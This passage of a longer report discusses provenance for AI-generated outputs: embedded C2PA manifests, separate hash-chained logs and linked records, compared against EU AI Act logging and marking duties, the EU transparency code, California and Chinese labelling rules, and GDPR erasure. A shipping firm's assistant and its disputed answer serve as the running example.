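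Thomas Bause Mason of the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers, which sets many broadcasting standards, argued that professional systems aren't yet ready to carry provenance from end to end. Fixing only MXF, a common format in professional editing, wouldn't be enough, because footage also travels over live links and through playout systems. He wants the existing standards to carry manifests, or at least an identifier that leads to one.

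These are opinions from interviews, so they don't show how often manifests get lost. They're still quite persuasive because Sony and Adobe both have an interest in presenting the technology as ready.

*Ensuring Video Authenticity with C2PA on AWS* describes open-source software for signing segmented video, developed with the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Norsk, a live-streaming product, can check an incoming stream, sign its own output and link each new manifest to the one it received. If it has no verified manifest for an incoming segment, it signs the segment without the link and notifies the operator. The operator can then find out where the chain broke, although this doesn't repair it.

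Even a partial provenance chain can save a newsroom work. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs a provenance committee at IPTC, told TV Technology that signed footage from a trusted source could get an "express lane" through fact-checking. Unsigned footage might need more manual checks, but it wouldn't automatically be suspicious.

### What a log can store about media

Separate logs avoid most of these format problems, since a log entry looks much the same whether it describes text or video. A video is too large to put in a log, so the firm would store it separately, like any large payload, and log its hash and address.

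If the firm makes three versions of the spoken summary at different qualities, it can log a hash for each, but not for the version that a customer's messaging app makes.

Streamplace, a livestreaming service, reduces this problem by putting every one-second segment into a standard form before hashing it. Two programs that package the same compressed video differently should then get the same hash. This won't help if a platform compresses the video again, because that changes the underlying data.

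Transcripts need their own records. If the auditor runs the spoken summary through speech recognition, another model produces the transcript and may introduce errors, such as writing "for days" instead of "four days". The log should therefore record which program made the transcript and from which recording, and the firm should keep the recording.

If a text-to-speech program read the firm's paragraph aloud, the script already shows what the assistant said, so nobody needs a transcript. Some newer models generate speech directly, without a script. The recording is then the only exact record of the output, and it takes up much more space than a paragraph and is harder to search.

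Chat answers raise another problem because the text appears as the model writes it. If the customer presses "stop" halfway through, or copies a sentence before the answer is finished, she has an unsigned fragment, because the invisible manifest goes at the end and its hash covers the complete text. The log should record how much of the answer the harness had sent when she stopped or copied it, as well as any complete version.

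### A parent record for the shipping answer

The paragraph, the chart and the speech have different formats, but they came from the same query. The firm can keep them together with a parent record that lists all three:

```json
{
  "answer": "answer-884",
  "time": "2026-09-07T09:14:05Z",
  "parts": [
    { "id": "paragraph", "format": "text/plain", "hash": "b7d0" },
    { "id": "chart", "format": "image/png", "hash": "19ac" },
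    { "id": "speech", "format": "audio/wav", "hash": "e45f",
      "made_from": "paragraph" }
  ],
  "tool_results": ["receipt-5f2c"],
  "signature": "the firm's signature on everything above"
}
```

Someone with an unaltered copy of any part can hash it and find it in the list without having the other two. The auditor can use the receipt to find the delay figures. The "made_from" field helps with the complaint because it shows that the wrong number in the speech was copied from the paragraph and isn't a second mistake.

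If the paragraph is a single predictable sentence, its hash can reveal the text. Anyone with the parent record can hash "The average wait at Rotterdam is 1 day", then the same sentence with "2 days", and so on until one matches. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and giving that number only to people who are entitled to check.

Suppose the customer pastes the paragraph into an email, crops the chart, and sends the speech through an app that compresses it. The table shows what could still be established under each of the three positions, assuming the firm had signed and watermarked everything it could.

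| Part and change | Embedded record | Separate log | Linked record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the paragraph, pasted | Nothing | The full answer and its sources, if the firm searches for the sentence | Probably nothing, since the text is too short |
| Whole paragraph, pasted | The firm's manifest, if the invisible characters survive and the visible text is unchanged | The same, and an exact match if the text is unchanged | At most a sign that an AI system wrote it |
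| Chart, cropped in an editor that supports C2PA | The editor's manifest, with the firm's inside it | The original chart and its sources, once someone identifies it | The stored manifest, if the mark or fingerprint still works |
| Chart, cropped in another program | Nothing, or a failed check | The same, but with no manifest to help identify it | The same as in the row above |
| Speech, compressed by the app | Probably nothing | The original recording and script, which somebody can compare by ear | The stored manifest, if the mark survived and holds an identifier |

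The log works unusually well for text. An ordinary text search can find eight words in a stored answer, whereas a fragment of a picture doesn't match the stored file's hash. The search might return several customers who asked about Rotterdam that week, so the auditor would also need a rough date. Only the firm can run the search. The colleague, who has only the first sentence, can't establish where it came from by any of the three methods.

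The linked record helps him most with pictures, and the embedded one is simplest for files that nobody has changed. The firm could make things easier by offering the answer as a PDF. One manifest would then cover both the paragraph and the chart, though the speech would still need its own file. A customer forwarding the paragraph and chart would also have less reason to copy them separately.

It would also help if every part identified the same parent record. The parts can't contain the parent's hash, because the firm needs the hashes of the finished parts before it can calculate the parent's. The firm can choose the name "answer-884" in advance and write it into the manifests of the chart and the speech. The name alone proves very little, since anyone could put it into the manifest of an unrelated chart. The colleague should accept the link only if the firm's signed parent record also lists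 the hash of the original chart.

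## What the law requires to be recorded, marked and erased

The shipping firm's choice of records also depends on the law. European law requires logs from some AI systems and machine-readable marks on the outputs of many more. It also lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. The logs are for the companies that run a system and the authorities that supervise them, so they suit readers like the auditor, while the marks are for readers like the colleague, who has only the file.

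### Logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs only for high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control (Annex III). An assistant that answers questions about port delays almost certainly falls outside both groups. If the firm also bought a system to rank applicants for jobs at its depots, that system would need logs because Annex III covers hiring.

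The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks and substantial changes, to the maker's monitoring of the system after sale, or to the user's monitoring of its operation.

Article 12 specifies log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the maker must work out which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool calls, hash chains or a second writer, and Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A log that the vendor can freely edit might satisfy the wording of Article 12,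 though the Act's separate cybersecurity rules may require more.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that makes the system) and the deployer (the company that uses it) each to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the hiring system runs on the vendor's servers, the shipping firm may have no logs under its control, so its contract with the vendor should specify who keeps them and who can read them.

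Authorities can request a provider's logs under Article 21. A rejected applicant has no similar right to the whole log, but she can request her personal data under data protection law.

### When the logging duties start

The logging duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

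Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a model of hiring system is lawfully on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it and to later copies only once its design changes significantly. The shipping firm could therefore buy an old design in 2029 and have no legal duty to log the system's decisions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption quickly, but vendors will have plenty of room to argue about what counts as "significant".

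Two standards should eventually supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao, using drafts from September 2026, describes guidance on logging as still in preparation. The European standard would matter more to the firm because, once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements it covers. An international standard doesn't have this effect unless Europe adopts it.

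### Marks on synthetic outputs

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the outputs in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificially generated or manipulated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Exceptions include tools that only assist with standard editing.

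The shipping firm is probably a provider, because it offers the assistant under its own name, even if it rents the model. The paragraph and the speech are clearly synthetic. The chart's status is less clear, because an ordinary plotting program drew it on the model's instructions. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI system generated the chart, but marking it would cost less than the dispute.

A mark showing only that AI made the chart would satisfy the duty, even without the model version, inputs or tool results. The firm could therefore comply fully and still be unable to explain the four-day figure.

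Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, but under a transition the European Union added that July, systems on the market before August 2 have until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. If the firm launched its assistant in June, it could lawfully issue an unmarked chart on September 7, but if it launched in mid-August, it had to mark outputs from the first day.

### What the code of practice adds

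The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) translates Article 50 into practical steps. It uses "will" for measures signatories must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

They conclude that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for images, audio, video and "containerised" text, meaning text in a format that can hold metadata. Signatories will therefore use two layers:

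- Metadata records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The signatory signs it digitally and adds a timestamp if the system has access to the time.
- An invisible watermark in the content itself backs up the metadata.

IPTC (2026) argues that only C2PA currently fits the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name C2PA. IPTC has an interest in that reading because it maintains a vocabulary that C2PA manifests use, but no other signed format seems to have comparable support.

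For free-form text, the code requires only a watermark. C2PA can embed metadata in such text as invisible characters, although Bontcheva and colleagues reason that the text cannot carry any. The method is fragile enough that the exemption from metadata seems sensible. Very short text needs no watermark either, but the code requires one above 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), while accepting that it may be less reliable.

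The table applies these rules to the shipping answer, assuming that a PDF counts as containerised text and that AI generated the chart.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about Rotterdam, in a chat | Not required | Apparently not required |
| A 500-word answer, in a chat | Not required | Required |
| Paragraph and chart in one PDF | Required | Required |
| Chart as a PNG | Required | Required |
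| Spoken summary as an audio file | Required | Required |

The sentence with the mistake may therefore reach the customer with no mark at all, while the same sentence in a PDF needs two.

A signatory can rely on marks that a model provider or another supplier adds, but it remains responsible for the result. The code also allows a single layer of marking for some physical products whose outputs can't leave a closed environment.

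#### Logs, lookups and stripped metadata

A linked record is optional under the code. IPTC notes that the code lists fingerprinting or logging as a third mechanism, which needs a registry. "Logging" seems to mean storing outputs so the provider can recognise them later, which is different from recording a system's events under Article 12. A signatory could store every chart it generated without recording any of the queries behind them.

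Signatories must also keep existing metadata marks, as far as is feasible, when someone feeds marked content into their systems. Their terms of use must forbid users to strip metadata from AI-generated content. These rules should reduce careless loss of metadata, but they do little to stop forgers, who are unlikely to follow terms of use.

Signatories must give the public free access to detection through software, a service, or a published specification that others can implement. For free-form text, they may restrict the detector to verified experts. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can use an industry standard that routes each query to the right detector, or put a readable signpost in the content that identifies the detector. With either, the colleague would no longer have to try Google's checker and then OpenAI's. But the code doesn't require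 watermarks to link to a full manifest, so he may still learn only that some company's AI made the chart.

#### What signing the code changes

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should make enforcement more predictable. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The July regulation confirms that codes of this kind create no presumption of conformity. A company that chooses another method must itself show that the method meets the four requirements.

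The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Stability AI and xAI were not on the list, although all of them run services that sign outputs or have adopted C2PA in some form. All five must still comply with Article 50 for systems they offer in the EU.

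### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. It applies to providers whose publicly accessible generative systems have more than a million monthly users, so it would probably cover the company behind the shipping assistant's model but not the firm. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

The Act requires a hidden disclosure that lists the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. This is considerably more than Article 50 requires, and the version number alone would help the auditor. The disclosure can contain the information directly or link to a permanent website that does, so California permits both embedded and linked records. Providers must also give users the option of a visible label and offer the public a free detection tool.

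Under the amendment, from January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it where this is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer users the option of a hidden disclosure. If platforms comply, the rules for them could help the colleague more than any improvement to the manifest, because when he doesn't receive one, it is usually because a platform stripped it.

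China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of synthetic content, including text, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label records that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and label the posts accordingly. If a file has no hidden label but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content.

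The Chinese measures also allow a provider to supply an output without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a log that includes the recipient's details for at least six months. An authority can use this log to trace the file to a person, even though an ordinary viewer sees no label.

| Jurisdiction | Record in or on the output | Link to a stored record | Log |
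|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Machine-readable mark on all four media | Optional under the code | Events of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| California | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio | Allowed instead of direct disclosure | No general duty in this Act |
| China | Visible labels and metadata | Not required, though a content number can support one | For outputs supplied without a visible label |

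### How long to keep a log

Logging duties require companies to keep records, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask for their data to be erased. There are exceptions, including data that the company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

Suppose that, once the logging duties apply, a job applicant asks the firm to erase her data three months after the hiring system ranked her. The AI Act requires the firm to keep the log for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations, so each law makes an exception for the other. Regulators will probably let the firm keep a normal six-month log, though the wording should be clearer.

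The firm cannot use the six-month minimum to justify keeping the port assistant's logs, because the minimum does not apply to it. The firm can keep the log of the disputed answer while the complaint is open, because it may need the log for a legal claim. To keep the logs of thousands of other customers who asked about Rotterdam without complaining, the firm needs a separate justification and a deletion date.

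| Rule | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| China's labelling measures | Logs of outputs supplied without a visible label | At least six months |
| GDPR | Personal data in any of these records | No longer than the purpose requires |

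Keeping logs for only six months may not be enough to protect the provider. The EU's AI Office can impose fines up to five years after an infringement ends if it supervises the system directly. A provider that deletes every log after six months would have no detailed evidence for most of that time. The July regulation also lets the AI Office order an operator to retain the data and documents needed to assess compliance. An operator that might receive such an order should be able to suspend automatic deletion for selected records without keeping everything else.

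### Erasing a payload without breaking the chain

Deleting a customer's question from a hash-chained log looks just like tampering if the entry's hash covers the question. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway that avoids this problem. The gateway runs on a separate machine, decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead, and logs each decision.

If $m_i$ is the customer's message, its digest is $d_i = H(m_i)$. The row's hash is

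$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel i \parallel J_i)$$

where $i$ is the row's number and $J_i$ is a standard JSON encoding of its meaningful fields, including the decision and the digest. The full message is encrypted in a separate column, which the hash doesn't cover. Erasure then works as follows:

1. The gateway encrypts the message and stores the encrypted copy beside the row.
2. It writes the decision and the digest into the row, then calculates the row's hash.
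3. When the retention period ends, a redaction pass empties the encrypted column and stamps the row as redacted.
4. The gateway adds a new row that records the redaction.
5. An auditor recalculates the chain. $J_i$ hasn't changed, so every hash still matches.

The auditor can still confirm that the gateway allowed a call, where that decision falls in the sequence, and that somebody later cleared the message. A firm might use privacy as an excuse to remove embarrassing evidence. The record of the redaction doesn't prevent that, but an investigator would know which messages to ask about.

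Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that more often means destroying an encryption key. The gateway encrypts everything under one master key, which must be kept to decrypt other customers' messages. Anyone with that key and an old backup containing the encrypted message can therefore still read it.

A firm could instead encrypt each record with its own random key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. This would make every copy of the encrypted message unreadable, including forgotten ones. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 records would take up only 3.2 megabytes. The flight recorder's per-event keys wouldn't work for this, because anyone with its master secret can derive them again. The firm would also have to delete the key from backups of the key store, which is the original problem on a much smaller scale.

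#### What remains in the log

As with the hashes in the parent record, somebody can test guesses against the digest of a short or predictable message. Suppose a field contains nothing but a ten-digit phone number. There are $10^{10}$ possible numbers, and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second would need

$$\frac{10^{10}}{10^{9} \text{ per second}} = 10 \text{ seconds}$$

to test them all. Long free-form questions are much harder to guess, but somebody who already suspects what the customer wrote can test that exact wording.

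Including a random number (called a salt) in the hash also works here, as long as the firm deletes the salt along with the message. But then the customer can't use the digest to prove what she asked unless she kept both the salt and her own copy of the message. The digest is useful as evidence only while somebody can match it to a message, and it remains a privacy risk for the same reason.

Other fields may identify people too. The gateway records a reason for each refusal, which can include a file path. If the firm names folders after its customers, that path could put a customer's name in the chain. Removing the name later would change the row's hash, so the firm would have to break the chain or start a new one. The firm should therefore keep names and free text out of the hashed fields from the start.

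Kodathala's test suite includes crypto-erasure, and all 58 tests pass. This is good evidence that the software does what its author intended, but the paper doesn't analyse whether the result legally counts as erasure.

### Whether a cleared payload counts as erased

The GDPR doesn't define erasure in technical terms, and European regulators have been cautious about what counts as erasure on blockchains. In 2018, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that destroying the secret behind an encrypted or suitably hashed entry can make the data practically inaccessible. It said this comes close to the effects of erasure, but didn't say the two were equivalent. The European Data Protection Board's 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains start from the stricter position that encrypted or hashed personal data is generally still personal data.

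Whether a record is personal data may also depend on who holds it. In a 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it; it depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. A timestamp authority that receives only the root hash of a thousand log entries probably can't identify anyone, but the shipping firm probably can, because it still has the customer's account number and the row that refers to it.

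A firm can reasonably defend aiAuthZ's approach if it salts the digests, clears the backups and keeps names out of the rows. The remaining record would show only that the gateway allowed some call at some point, and a regulator might accept that the firm needs this for security. If the rows still contain account numbers, the firm is keeping personal data and needs a legal ground for doing so, however thoroughly it has destroyed the messages. The firm would be unwise to promise customers "complete erasure" just because the chain still verifies.

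### Records that nobody can recall

One advantage of a log is that the firm usually knows where it is. If the firm embeds the customer's question in the chart's manifest and she forwards the chart, her colleague receives the question too. The firm can publish a redacted version, but it can't make him delete the copy he already has. The signature makes this slightly worse for her, because it proves that the question came from the firm's system.

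Kodathala's receipts illustrate the conflict. Each is a QR code that contains identifiers, a hash of the message and a keyed authentication tag. The QR format is meant to let the receipt survive forwarding, screenshots and compression. In tests of eight conditions with 25 receipts each, an average of 94 percent still verified, while an ordinary detached signature worked only on the untouched file. That durability is useful if somebody disputes an approval, but clearing the message at the gateway does not affect a receipt in somebody else's inbox.

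WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked in its comments on the second draft of the EU's code that personal data in provenance records be limited to what is strictly necessary or what the user has actively chosen. It also proposed letting signatories remove personal information when the person asks, or when the provenance record doesn't need it. The exception would cover only personal information, so a company couldn't use it to remove the statement that AI made a file.

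This proposal addresses a conflict between two worthwhile rules, one requiring metadata to be preserved and the other allowing it to be removed. Suppose an activist uses an AI tool to edit a video of a protest, and the original file's metadata contains her name. A strict duty to preserve metadata would keep her name attached to a file that the police may see. Stripping all the metadata would remove her name, but also the evidence that the footage came from a camera. Separating personal details from the rest of the record seems the right approach if the software can tell them apart, which may be harder when a name is in the middle of a prompt than when it is in a labelled field.

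In the final code, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage richer metadata only if it excludes privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary or the user requests it, it must comply with data protection law, and they encourage signatories to store it in a separate part of the metadata. An editor could then remove the personal information and keep the AI disclosure, but copies already in circulation would still contain both.

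California's Act similarly requires a provider's detection tool to show information about the system that made a file and to withhold provenance data that could identify a user. This protects someone whose picture a stranger submits to the tool, but not if the stranger opens the file in other software.

A linked record is easier to withdraw. If the chart contains only a random identifier and the repository deletes the manifest, the identifier no longer leads to the customer's question in any copy of the chart, even copies the firm doesn't know about. Anyone who downloaded the manifest still has it, though, and the firm must contact each repository that holds a copy. Depositing the manifest in several repositories protects it if one closes but makes erasure harder. The firm can avoid most of this trouble by depositing a manifest without the customer's question and keeping the question only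 in its log.
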